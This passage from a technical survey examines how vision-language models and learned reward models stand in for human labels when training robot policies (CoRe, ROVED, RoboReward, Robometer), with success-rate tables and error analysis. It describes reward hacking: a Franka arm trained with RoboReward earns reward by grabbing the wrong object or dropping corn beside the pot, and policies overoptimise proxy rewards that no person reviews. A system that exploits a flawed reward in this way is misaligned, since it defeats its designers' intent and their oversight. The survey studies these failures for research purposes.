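|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball into goal | 1.3% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube into hole | 0% | 58.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 97.3% |
| Drawer | 0% | 100% | 100% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Button | 20.7% | 0% | 59.3% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Dial | 0% | 72.0% | 89.0% | 36.0% | 98.0% |
| Hammer | 11.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% | 49.3% | 98.0% |
| Peg | 0% | 14.7% | 88.0% | 36.0% | 100% |
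| Average | 4.8% | 56.8% | 83.4% | 59.0% | 99.0% |

CoRe nearly equals the benchmark's hand-written reward, which averages 99.3%, and needs only 500 labels per task, a tenth of what RL-VLM-F used. Much of CoRe's performance on these tasks comes from the code. But on tasks with a simulated cloth and a simulated glass of water, the reward model alone did better than the code alone, presumably because a few coordinates describe a crumpled cloth badly.

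Newer AI models helped less than combining the two rewards. On the hammer task, replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the reward model's success from 49.3% to 62.6%. Writing the code with GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-4.1 mini raised success only from 54.0% to 54.7%.

Ni and colleagues also trained policies in simulated copies of real scenes and ran them on a physical UR5 arm, 20 times per task. Policies trained with CoRe opened the drawer in 90% of attempts, turned the dial in 70% and drove in the nail in 80%. Those trained with RL-VLM-F succeeded in 65%, 45% and 35%, respectively.

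However, the same VLM labels are used to select the code and train the reward model. If the VLM consistently labels the wrong behaviour as better, both rewards are likely to be higher for that behaviour, so neither can be relied on to correct the other.

### What people still decide

People don't label comparisons in any of these systems, but they still write the goal, and its wording can specify much of the reward. For the cube, RL-VLM-F's goal was "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", which is close to a reward function in words. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that VLM reward models tend to do poorly without careful prompt engineering. CoRe also needs a picture of the finished task and a description of what the robot's measurements mean.

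People also decide what the VLM sees. For the Meta-World tasks, the RL-VLM-F researchers pointed the camera at the object, started the gripper close to it and made the robot invisible to focus the VLM on the object. Ni and colleagues did the same. An invisible gripper can't cause wrong labels by blocking the camera's view, as the visible gripper did in OpenAI's grasping experiment, but the VLM also can't see dangerous arm movements. With a physical robot, hiding the arm would require editing it out of the images.

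Finally, people have to check the results. The success rates in simulation depend on tests that people wrote for each benchmark, and people judged the Sawyer arm's attempts by eye. CoRe's goal for the hammer task was "to hammer the grey nail completely in with a red hammer". A robot that drives the nail in with the hammer's handle meets that goal as worded, and unless a separate test detects this, someone has to watch the robot to notice.

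## AI labels most comparisons and people the doubtful ones: ROVED

ROVED, the hybrid method of Ghosh and colleagues, involves people while the robot is still training. An embedding model labels every pair of clips, and an oracle, which can be a person or a VLM, relabels some of the doubtful ones. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, PrefVLM, in which the oracle was meant to be a person. Despite its name, PrefVLM also uses an embedding model. The experiments with both versions used simulated Meta-World tasks.

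### The training loop

ROVED adds an embedding model and a filter to PEBBLE's loop.

1. **Explore.** The arm takes 1,000 random steps, then 5,000 steps in which it earns reward only for reaching unfamiliar states.
2. **Start with the oracle.** The oracle labels 250 pairs, which give both the reward model and the embedding model their initial training.
3. **Label with the embedding model.** Every 3,000 steps, the algorithm draws 128 pairs of 50-step segments. The embedding model compares each frame with a sentence such as "Push and close a drawer" and adds up the 50 similarity scores. The segment with the higher total gets the preference label.
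4. **Filter the labels.** The algorithm measures the KL divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. It keeps labels with a low value and reverses those with a very high one.
5. **Ask the oracle.** From the pairs in between, the algorithm picks up to 32 at random for the oracle to label.
6. **Retrain both models.** The reward model trains on the kept labels, the reversed labels and the oracle's answers. The embedding model trains on the oracle's answers alone.
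7. **Improve the policy.** The algorithm rescores the stored experience and updates the policy, as PEBBLE does.

For a definite label, the KL divergence in step 4 equals −ln of the probability that the reward model gave to the labelled answer. This is the same surprise that RIME's filter uses.

The embedding model's own weights stay fixed in step 6. Training changes only small networks placed on top of it, which adjust the lists of numbers it produces for images and text. Besides the oracle's answers, these networks learn from an inverse-dynamics loss. A further network f receives the adjusted numbers for two consecutive frames, zₜ and zₜ₊₁, and predicts the action aₜ that the arm took between them. The loss is the squared error

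‖f(zₜ, zₜ₊₁) − aₜ‖².

This requires no labels, since the robot records its own actions. Predicting them requires the adjusted numbers to reflect small arm movements, which the original embedding model may barely capture.

### Where the lower threshold comes from

Cheng and colleagues derived the threshold for RIME, and ROVED uses it with the same settings. Suppose the reward model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. It then gives every right answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong answer. The surprise of a wrong label is therefore at least

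−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.5, right answers get a probability of at least 0.61 and wrong ones at most 0.39, so every wrong label has a surprise of at least 0.93. The approximation gives 0.94.

The algorithm adds some slack because a correct label can also be surprising when the robot has just started behaving in a new way. The slack is the standard deviation of the surprise values times a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training.

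The derivation starts from the loss on correct labels. The algorithm can't identify the correct labels, so it sets ρ to the highest loss among the labels it used after the last round of filtering. If wrong labels passed the filter, ρ partly measures how well the reward model fits them. The guarantee therefore holds only for a reward model whose predictions already roughly match every correct label.

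### One pair through the filter

Suppose the task is to open a drawer. In clip A the gripper pulls the drawer open slightly, and in clip B it hovers beside the handle. The embedding model's similarity scores total 15.5 for A and 15.0 for B, so it labels A as better. With ρ at 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.3 and a slack factor of 1, the lower threshold is 0.94 + 0.30 = 1.24. What happens to the label depends on how the reward model scores the same two clips.

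| Reward model's total for A minus its total for B | Probability it gives to A | Surprise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | Keep the label |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | Keep the label |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | The oracle may decide |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | Reverse the label to B |

The oracle receives only the pairs on which the embedding model and the reward model disagree. If the reward model has no preference, as in the second row, the embedding model's label is kept without review. The filter also does not depend on how close the embedding model's decision was. A difference of 0.01 between its totals would have produced the same label as a difference of 0.5.

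Small differences in reward can reach the upper threshold of 6.9, even though it corresponds to a probability of one in a thousand. The reward model scores each step between −1 and 1, and a segment has 50 steps, so an average difference of 0.14 per step is enough to reverse a label without any check by the oracle.

Reversing labels helped RIME when a scripted teacher flipped 30% of the labels at random. Without this step, success on the button task fell from 80% to 51%. In that experiment, a label that strongly contradicted the reward model was usually one of the random flips. It is less clear that such a label is usually wrong when it comes from an embedding model whose errors follow a pattern.

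### How many oracle labels ROVED saved

Ghosh and colleagues tested ROVED on eight tasks and compared it with PEBBLE, which gets all its labels from the oracle. On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE's success rate with half as many oracle labels. Their project page lists the label budgets for four tasks.

| Task | Oracle labels, ROVED | Oracle labels, PEBBLE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
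| Close a window | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Press a button | 1,500 | 4,000 | 63% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 25,000 | 80% |

ROVED's reward model trained on a total of 30,000 labels per task, so for the drawer task the embedding model supplied about 25,000, roughly as many as PEBBLE took from the oracle. Two other algorithms designed to need fewer labels, SURF and MRN, did worse than ROVED with the same number of oracle labels.

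The percentages depend partly on which budgets the researchers compared. They first ran PEBBLE with 1,000 to 30,000 labels to find the smallest budget that gave more than 50% success on each task. Someone who pays real annotators can't run that search without collecting the labels that the method is meant to save. Success rates also don't show differences in quality. With 2,000 labels, PEBBLE's policy pressed the button only after several attempts.

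ROVED saved the most labels when it reused an embedding model. The researchers retrained the model on door opening, then used it to start training on drawer opening. There, ROVED matched PEBBLE's 25,000-label result with 2,500 oracle labels, or 90% fewer. This figure excludes the labels used for door opening. PrefVLM's results allow a rough estimate of the saving across two tasks. PrefVLM needed 1,000 labels for a new task and 500 for a related one, while PEBBLE needed 2,000 for each. The total is 1,500 labels instead of 4,000, a saving of 63%, compared with 75% for the second task alone.

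ROVED also needed fewer queries when the oracle was a VLM, Gemini-Pro-1.5. It used 10,000 queries to do at least as well as RL-VLM-F did with 20,000. At five seconds per query, this cuts the waiting time from 28 hours to 14. The researchers tested this on only some of the tasks because of the cost.

### Which parts of the method matter

Without the oracle, the embedding model was almost useless for training policies. Policies failed when they trained directly on its similarity scores, and in PrefVLM's experiments they also failed when they trained on a reward model learned from its preference labels. This was true of both LIV, the default embedding model, and an alternative called DecisionNCE. With the full method, both worked on the task of sweeping an object into a hole, and DecisionNCE did slightly better.

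When the oracle labelled randomly chosen pairs instead of the doubtful ones, ROVED's policy did worse, but it could still outperform PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having many AI-generated labels and an embedding model that improves with the oracle's answers.

Retraining the embedding model matters later in a run. When the researchers left the model unchanged, success rose at first and then dropped. The same happened when they retrained it on the oracle's answers but removed the inverse-dynamics loss. Their explanation is that the oracle's answers are about the behaviour of an early, clumsy policy, so as the policy improves, the model has to label behaviour unlike anything it trained on, and its labels get worse.

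Both curves look like overoptimisation, since the policy kept training on a proxy reward while its success at the real task fell. But the labels and the reward model were also changing, so the curves don't prove it. Either way, stopping such a run early, or judging it by its first half, would give a misleading picture of the method.

### Why filtering failed without human labels

Ghosh and colleagues also tried PrefVLM's filter on the embedding model's labels without any human labels. It brought no significant improvement, and they concluded that filtering had amplified the errors. RIME, however, used much the same filter successfully.

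This probably happened because the reward model had learned from the labels it was supposed to check, as in the earlier example of the false grasp. If the embedding model prefers a hovering gripper to a slightly open drawer in 80% of such pairs, the reward model learns to give the wrong labels a surprise of 0.22 and the right ones 1.61. With a lower threshold of 1.24, the filter keeps the wrong labels and removes the right ones. The next round of training makes the reward model more certain. If the probability it gives the right answer falls below one in a thousand, the filter starts to reverse right labels too.

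RIME's scripted teacher made random errors, so correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every kind of pair and the reward model could learn the right pattern. Even so, RIME's results depended on its warm start, which first trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus. On Walker with 10% wrong labels, the full method scored 909. The filter without the warm start scored 688, less than the 749 that PEBBLE scored without any filter.

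In the hovering example, the correct labels have a surprise of 1.61, so they now fall in the band from which the algorithm picks pairs for the oracle. A reliable oracle confirms these labels, and each confirmation moves the reward model back toward the correct preference. The error can therefore be corrected even though the correct labels are a minority, provided that the oracle sees enough of these pairs before the reward model becomes too certain.

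*SPEAR* (2026) solves the starting problem without people. A VLM writes the code for a warm-up reward, and the arm trains with it while the VLM compares the results. Once exploration levels off, training switches to the reward model learned from those comparisons. A cautious prompt also lets the VLM give no preference when the images show too little. This improved the labels and let the arm learn tasks on which the original prompt had failed. However, the same VLM writes the warm-up reward and labels the comparisons, so an error in interpreting the task could affect both, whereas ROVED's 250 oracle labels come from a different source.

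### Who gave the "human" labels

The PrefVLM paper refers throughout to human feedback, but it describes no annotators, instructions or labelling interface. The ROVED paper mostly calls the source of feedback an oracle, which in this field usually means a scripted teacher that always gives the correct answer. The public PEBBLE code that Cheng and colleagues used is part of B-Pref, a benchmark built around scripted teachers.

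The number of labels also makes human annotators unlikely. The drawer experiments included PEBBLE with 15,000 and 25,000 labels, and ROVED, SURF and MRN with 5,000 each. Five runs of each add up to 275,000 labels for one task. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano's contractors took, the labeling would have taken 229 to 382 hours. The "human" labels almost certainly came from a scripted teacher, so the reported savings were measured with error-free labels.

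Replacing the oracle with real people would change the result in several ways, not all of them bad. ROVED sends the oracle pairs for which the reward model has a clear preference. If that preference reflects a visible difference, people may find these pairs easier to judge than the near ties that PEBBLE favours.

However, ROVED gives human mistakes more influence than the embedding model's. In PrefVLM's pseudocode, the reward model trains on every human answer, even those the filter would have rejected. The same answers retrain the embedding model, which then labels thousands more pairs. If people judged the drawer pairs and got 10% wrong, about 500 wrong labels would enter training, and any pattern in them could spread to the other 25,000. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that human bias could pass through the embedding model to the policy, but they didn't measure how much.

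A study with real people would also need a definition of a mistake. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* sometimes preferred the clip with the lower true total, even when they could see the totals. With such volunteers, ROVED might save fewer labels, or it might produce a policy that people like better but that scores lower on the benchmark.

### Errors that never reach a person

The algorithm sent the hovering gripper to the oracle because the embedding model sometimes labeled it correctly. Suppose the embedding model instead labels the hovering gripper as better every time. The reward model learns this and scores the hovering clip 3 points higher, which gives it a 0.95 probability of being the better clip. Each new wrong label then has a surprise of only 0.05 and passes the filter. Without correct labels to cause a disagreement, the algorithm has no reason to send such a pair to the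 oracle, so a person is less likely to see errors that the embedding model makes consistently.

The reward model learns from exact positions, while the embedding model takes images as input. The reward model can still learn most of the embedding model's mistakes that depend on the image's appearance, because the positions almost completely determine the image when the camera is fixed and the lighting is constant.

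The 250 labels at the start provide some protection. If problematic pairs make up 1% of the early experience, there is a 92% chance that the 250 include at least one, but at 0.1% the chance falls to 22%. A single correct label may also have little effect against hundreds of wrong ones, and the initial labels can't cover behaviour the policy discovers later.

Li and colleagues tested a similar case. They gave RIME wrong labels on the pairs where the reward model's predictions were already closest to the wrong label, and compared this with random errors at the same rate. The table shows average scores over five runs in simulation.

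| Task | Wrong labels | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Running robot | Match the reward model | 565 | 531 | 408 | 26 |
| Quadruped | Random | 575 | 328 | 313 | 102 |
| Quadruped | Match the reward model | 508 | 432 | 85 | 79 |
| Walker | Random | 848 | 633 | 363 | 120 |
| Walker | Match the reward model | 898 | 822 | 550 | 217 |

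Label errors that matched the reward model did more harm than random errors on the running robot at every error rate, and on Quadruped at three of the four rates, although the scores varied widely between runs. On Walker they did less harm. One possible reason is that a fairly accurate reward model is wrong mainly about pairs that are nearly equal, where a wrong label does little harm. A less accurate model would also be wrong about pairs that matter more, and labels that match it would reinforce serious mistakes.

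This evidence about ROVED is indirect because RIME has no oracle. An oracle would have corrected other labels, and some of those corrections might have changed the reward model's predictions for the affected pairs. Li and colleagues also needed the true reward to place the errors so precisely. An embedding model could produce a similar pattern without the true reward if the reward model learned the embedding model's mistakes from its labels.

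Retraining the embedding model may also reveal these errors. If the oracle's answers on other pairs improve the model, it may begin to label new hovering clips correctly. Those labels would contradict the reward model, and the pairs could then go to the oracle. But in PrefVLM's pseudocode, both the retraining and the questions to the oracle stop when the label budget runs out, while the embedding model keeps labelling. ROVED's budget for closing a door is 1,000 labels, of which 750 remain after the start. At 32 per round, they could run out after 24 rounds, or about 72,000 steps of practice. If the policy finds a way to exploit the reward after that, no person will be asked about it.

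How much this matters depends on the kind of mistake the AI makes. Li and colleagues used three sizes of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL to label pairs of images. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model mislabeled 46% of the pairs, mostly those whose images looked alike. The policy trained on its labels still scored −201, compared with −2,237 for a policy trained on labels with random errors at the same rate (higher is better). Consistent errors like these can go unreviewed without doing much harm. On the harder task of pushing a ball into a goal, 30% to 46% of labels were wrong, depending on the model's size, and no policy learned the task.

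A simple safeguard would be to use part of the oracle's budget to check labels that passed the filter. If 500 of the 5,000 drawer labels were used on random pairs from this group, an error affecting 1% of the group would come up about five times. ROVED's experiments compared selected pairs with random ones but didn't test a mixture. The check would also need a judge who can see the mistake. In Li and colleagues' ball task, the goal sometimes hid most of the ball, and they note that a human teacher could miss it as the VLM did.

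## AI scores in place of human success marks: RoboReward and Robometer

ROVED, like PEBBLE, learns a new reward model for each task, so every task needs its own labels. RoboReward and Robometer are VLMs trained once, on recordings of many robots, and then used to provide the reward for new tasks. The user gives the model an instruction such as "pull the drawer out", and the model scores a video of each attempt. The training data includes both human and AI judgements, but nobody has to judge the robot while it practises.

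### How RoboReward gets its failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, began by testing which kind of score works best. On three simulated tasks, they trained a VLM to imitate the simulator's verdicts and used its answers as the reward. Scores for partial progress worked nearly as well as the true reward, while plain success marks worked much worse. They therefore chose whole-number scores for the state at the end of an attempt:

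- 1: nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- 2: there is a small but insufficient change.
- 3: there is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several smaller ones.
- 4: the result misses one minor requirement.
- 5: the result meets every requirement.

The training set has 45,072 scored attempts. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies on tasks they choose and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted these scores to the five-point scale. RoboArena contains many natural failures, but all on one type of robot. The other attempts come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations by 22 types of robot. These demonstrations are successes, and a model trained only on a robot's successes can learn to give that robot a 5 every time.

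The researchers turned videos of successes into examples of failure and partial success in two ways. The first, relabelling, pairs the same video with a different instruction. GPT-5 mini describes what the robot did and plans instructions that the video would satisfy less well, a small language model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini checks the results. For example, if the robot put a pepper in a pot, the video gets partial credit for the instruction to put the pepper on the shelf and none for the instruction to clean the pot. The second, clipping, keeps the original instruction but ends the video early, so a video of a robot opening a drawer stops while the drawer is still closed or only partly open. GPT-5 mini checks the scores for the clipped videos too.

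People verified only the test set. For each example, one annotator watched the video and accepted or rejected the proposed score, and the researchers discarded the rejected examples. The annotator's screen also showed GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score, which may have made annotators more likely to accept it.

The finished models are versions of the open VLM Qwen3-VL with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, called RoboReward 4B and 8B.

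### What the benchmark measures

The 2,831 verified test examples form RoboRewardBench. The benchmark uses mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the correct score. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2. The table lists some of the 22 models that Lee and colleagues tested.

| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
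|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The overall error is an unweighted average over 23 subsets, so RoboArena counts for only one twenty-third of it despite supplying 1,000 of the 2,831 examples. RoboArena is also the only subset with natural failures and scores originally given by people. The extra training lowered the 8B model's error by just 0.08 on RoboArena, compared with 0.23 overall.

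GPT-5 mini ranks second overall but only fifth of the 22 models on RoboArena. It probably had an advantage on the other subsets, because it planned the false instructions and had already removed made-up failures whose scores it marked as wrong.

An experiment with the 4B model supports this. The VLM's overall error was 1.032 with no robot training, 1.450 after training without the made-up failures, and 0.845 after training with them. On RoboArena, the made-up failures made little difference (0.797 without them and 0.806 with them). They clearly taught the model to recognise other made-up failures. But the benchmark has no natural failures for most of the robots, so it can't show whether the model recognises those too.

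Accuracy also varies greatly between robots. RoboReward 8B has an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of two arms unfolding a towel. On VIOLA, a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error is 1.200, compared with 0.700 for the same VLM without the extra training. The towel and VIOLA sets each contributed fewer than 170 training examples, but so did two other sets on which the error is below 0.5. The model's average error of 0.665 is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge a particular robot.

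### Newer models

The general models in the table are now out of date. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested some newer ones on the simpler question of whether the robot succeeded. Given four frames per attempt, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 93.3% on 268 attempts by a small SO-101 arm. On 135 videos from the robotics community, Claude Opus was right 94.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 92.6%. The community set originally had 200 videos, but the labeller found 65 too ambiguous to judge. A robot that trains with an AI reward will also produce ambiguous attempts, which still need a score.

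Chen also trained a specialised judge, RoboJev. It scored 95.2% on the SO-101 arm, but its training data included some recordings of that arm. On 459 attempts from labs and robots outside its robot-specific training, it scored 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it started from. As with RoboReward on VIOLA, extra training on robot videos did not help with every robot.

*Robo2Process* (2026) continues training the RoboReward models and reports a lower overall error on RoboRewardBench for both the 4B and 8B models. On RoboArena, the 4B model's error fell from 1.089 to 1.046, but the 8B model's rose slightly, from 0.996 to 1.018. These starting errors are well above the 0.806 and 0.768 in the original results, so scores from different test runs are hard to compare.

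### Human and AI rewards on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then compared human and AI rewards on a physical WidowX arm. The arm started with a policy trained on demonstrations. This policy put a toy monkey on a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Reinforcement learning adjusted the random noise from which the policy generates its actions, leaving the policy unchanged. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, with a reward only at the end of each attempt. The human reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and the AI rewards were scores from 1 to 5.

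| Reward | Monkey on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Human success marks | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 50% means 10 successes. The 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 70% for that result and 53% to 89% for the human reward's 75%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 19% of the time on the monkey task and 66% of the time on the drawer task (by Fisher's exact test). These trials therefore don't establish that human marks are better, though they may well be.

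RoboReward's advantage over Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google trained for robotics, is better supported. Chance would produce gaps this large about 1% of the time on the monkey task and 5% on the drawer task. On both tasks, the improvement over the starting policy is too large to be luck. However, the paper gives only one result for each reward and task. More trials of the same policy would not show how much a second training run might differ.

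The comparison also changes both the judge and the scale. In simulation, learned progress scores worked better than learned success marks, so a person giving scores from 1 to 5 might have trained the robot faster than one giving only success marks.

Gemini scored some failures too high and some successes too low. It gave 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel. When the researchers asked for a description of the failed drawer attempt, Gemini wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It identified the objects correctly but described the usual course of events instead of what happened.

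### What the correlation of 0.83 covers

In the three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. They compared versions of one reward model saved at different stages of its training, plus the VLM it started from. The policies had already learned from demonstrations, and the "correct" scores used to measure accuracy came from the simulator.

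The correlation therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that further training on the correct scores for a task gives a better reward for that task. It is weaker evidence for comparing two different models with similar errors. For example, a model has a mean absolute error of 0.48 if it scores 48 out of 100 attempts one level too low, or if it scores 88 correctly and gives the other 12 a 5 instead of a 1. The first pattern of errors mostly preserves the ranking of attempts, but the second gives the robot the full reward for 12 failed attempts.

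On the real robot, policies trained with the more accurate of the two AI models performed better, but two models are too few to establish a correlation. Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress rewards makes the related point that an accurate progress estimate may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately.

### How Robometer uses comparisons

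Progress scores for failed attempts are hard to produce. Giving frame t of T a score of t/T works for successful demonstrations, but not for an attempt in which the robot gets halfway and drops the object. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) handles this by comparing whole attempts, since it is often clear which of two attempts is better even when neither has a reliable score.

Robometer also starts from Qwen3-VL, in the 4-billion-parameter size. Its training set, RBM-1M, contains just over a million attempts by 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people. In training, the model receives one instruction and two videos of eight frames each. It predicts the progress in each frame of the first video, whether each of those frames shows a completed task, and which video follows the instruction better. Training minimises the sum of three losses with equal weights:

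L = L(progress) + L(success) + L(preference).

The pairs of videos come from three sources.

1. **Better and worse attempts.** The model sees a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts with different human scores.
2. **Right and wrong tasks.** For the instruction "open the drawer", a video of a drawer opening beats a video of a towel being folded. The towel video also gets a progress target of zero in every frame.
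3. **Forward and rewound videos.** The drawer opens in one video. In the other it opens and then closes again, because part of the recording runs backwards, and the progress targets fall accordingly.

For these comparisons, Robometer takes both videos as input together and outputs the probability that one is better, instead of using the Bradley-Terry formula. This probability describes a pair of videos, so it is not a reward. When a robot trains with Robometer, the reward is the predicted progress, and the comparisons help only because the same network predicts both progress and preferences.

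Training on comparisons between attempts and including real failures both seem to help. Liang and colleagues measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in new scenes, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons without any real failures raised this to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64. RoboReward 4B scored 0.50 and the 8B version 0.47, even though the 8B version is far ahead on RoboRewardBench. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data had an error of 0.75 on that benchmark, compared with 0.845 for RoboReward 4B, so part of the improvement comes from the training method rather than the larger dataset.

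Single images worked poorly for these comparisons. When GPT-5 mini compared only the final frames, as RL-VLM-F does, it picked the better attempt 55.5% of the time. Robometer, which used the full videos, was right 82.5% of the time.

### When RoboReward rewarded the wrong object

Liang and colleagues also used both models to train a physical Franka arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy, a general-purpose robot model called π0, succeeded in 20% of trials. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the success rate was 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. These figures again come from 20 trials each, and chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time.

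The training records help explain the gap. RoboReward correctly identified 6 successful attempts but marked 45 failures as successes. Robometer correctly identified 18 and marked no failures as successes. In many of the attempts RoboReward misjudged, the arm had picked up something other than the bowl.

These mistakes had a large effect because the reward model also determined when an attempt ended. The robot received −1 for every step without success and 0 for success, plus the model's score between 0 and 1. An attempt could last 240 steps. If the arm grasped a cup at step 60 and RoboReward gave it a score of 1, the attempt ended with a reward of 1 for that step, and the robot skipped 180 steps that could each earn at most 0. The robot could therefore raise its total reward by grabbing the nearest object.

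In the second task, the arm had to put a corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. This gap, 14 successes against 4, is very unlikely to be due to chance. The starting policy often dropped the corn beside the pot, and RoboReward often gave this a 5 and let the robot move on to the lid. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, which is fairly direct evidence that scoring failures as successes reinforced the wrong behaviour.

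RoboReward was at a disadvantage in these experiments. Lee and colleagues designed it to give one score at the end of an attempt, but here it also had to score unfinished attempts, and the researchers used its smaller version. Still, its training was meant to prevent mistakes like these, since the relabelled examples included attempts with the wrong object, which should score 1. But those examples were smooth demonstrations paired with a false instruction, and they may not have prepared the model for a policy's clumsy attempts in a cluttered scene.

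Liang and colleagues found a similar problem when a small robot arm learned from a fixed set of recordings of good and bad attempts. RoboReward often gave bad attempts high scores, and policies trained on those scores did no better than policies trained on plain success marks. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded about 2.4 times as often as the best alternative on each of two tasks.

### Policies that start from nothing

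In all the real-robot training above, the robots already succeeded some of the time before training began. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead used the same reward models to train policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks. The average success rate was 8.1% with RoboReward and 4.4% with Robometer. It was 8.8% with a reward given only for completing the task, which untrained robots rarely earn, and 67.0% with the benchmarks' own rewards.

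RoboStep, the researchers' own method, reached 49.0%. It divides a task into steps and asks a VLM only whether the current step is complete. Within each step, the reward comes from AI-written code that reads the positions of objects from the simulator. The result shows that RoboReward and Robometer can fail as rewards for an untrained robot, though not that RoboStep judges video better, since the other two had only images to work from. An untrained arm moves mostly at random, but the reward models were trained on demonstrations and on failures by robots with some skill, so they may be unable to tell one kind of random movement from another.

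### How label errors get into the models

An error in RoboArena's human scores can enter both the training and the test data. If evaluators tend to give 90 points to a drawer that is not quite open, and the five levels divide the range equally, such attempts count as a 5 in both sets. Lee and colleagues separated the sets by task description, not by evaluator, so the same people's habits can affect both. A model that reproduces the evaluators' lenient scoring then does well on the test. The annotators who verified the test set could reject such scores, but only if they judged more strictly than the evaluators.

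The scores for made-up failures depend on GPT-5 mini. Recordings often continue after the task is done, so a clipped video doesn't always show an unfinished task. Liang and colleagues estimated when the task is complete in each of their data sources. In one set that RoboReward also uses, the task is complete 76% of the way through the recording, and in another, 70%. A clip that ends at 80% would usually show a finished task but have a score for an incomplete one, and GPT-5 mini would have to detect the mismatch. Chen also used clipped videos as failures to train RoboJev, but gave them less weight and warns that some may be mislabelled.

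Checking the test set doesn't fully reveal these errors. When the annotators rejected a wrong score, the example was removed from the test set instead of being given a correct score, while similar examples stayed in the training set with their wrong scores. The test set therefore contains fewer of the cases where the model is most likely to have learned something false. The share of examples the annotators rejected would be a useful estimate of the error rate in the training data, but the paper doesn't report it.

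Robometer's training data, RBM-1M, includes all 45,072 of RoboReward's training examples, so Robometer inherits some of these errors. Robometer uses RoboArena's human scores a second time, to decide which of two attempts is better. The million other attempts in RBM-1M make any errors a smaller share of the data but don't correct them.

Robometer's training data also has errors. To find out when a task is complete, the researchers watched ten videos from each source and chose the point by which nine of the ten had finished. They applied that point to the whole source, which in one case had more than 200,000 attempts. Roughly one attempt in ten therefore gets full marks a little too early. The rule for wrong tasks can also fail. One source has videos labelled "pick orange" and others labelled "put all the oranges in the basket". If the two are paired, the basket video can get zero progress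 for picking an orange, although the robot picked several.

The route that is hardest to check involves SOAR, a collection of attempts in which a robot practised on its own and a VLM decided whether it had succeeded. Many of these labels were wrong, so Liang and colleagues used another VLM, Qwen3-VL 4B, to filter out the mislabelled attempts, which removed 45% of the collection. RBM-1M includes 16,812 of the remaining attempts. Robometer is itself trained from Qwen3-VL 4B. If that model mistakes a gripper in front of a handle for one holding the handle, it will tend to keep wrong labels that match this mistake and remove correct ones that don't. Robometer then starts with the same tendency, and training on the remaining labels reinforces it.

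In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) avoid human and AI scores by labelling each frame only with its position in a recording. This removes the judges' mistakes, but it treats elapsed time as progress, and the reported accuracy measures agreement with the same time-based labels. In the RoboStep tests, their progress model led to an average success rate of 6.5%, between the rates for Robometer and RoboReward.

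## Human success marks and corrections with a learned value model: π*0.6

RoboReward and Robometer replace the person who marks each attempt. A person still does this in training π*0.6, a robot policy described in a paper of the same name by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence. An expert also sometimes takes over the controls. People mark success only at the end of each attempt, and a learned value model estimates how close the robot was to success at every earlier moment. These two kinds of signal are not independent, because the value model learns what success is from the human marks.

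### How RECAP trains a policy

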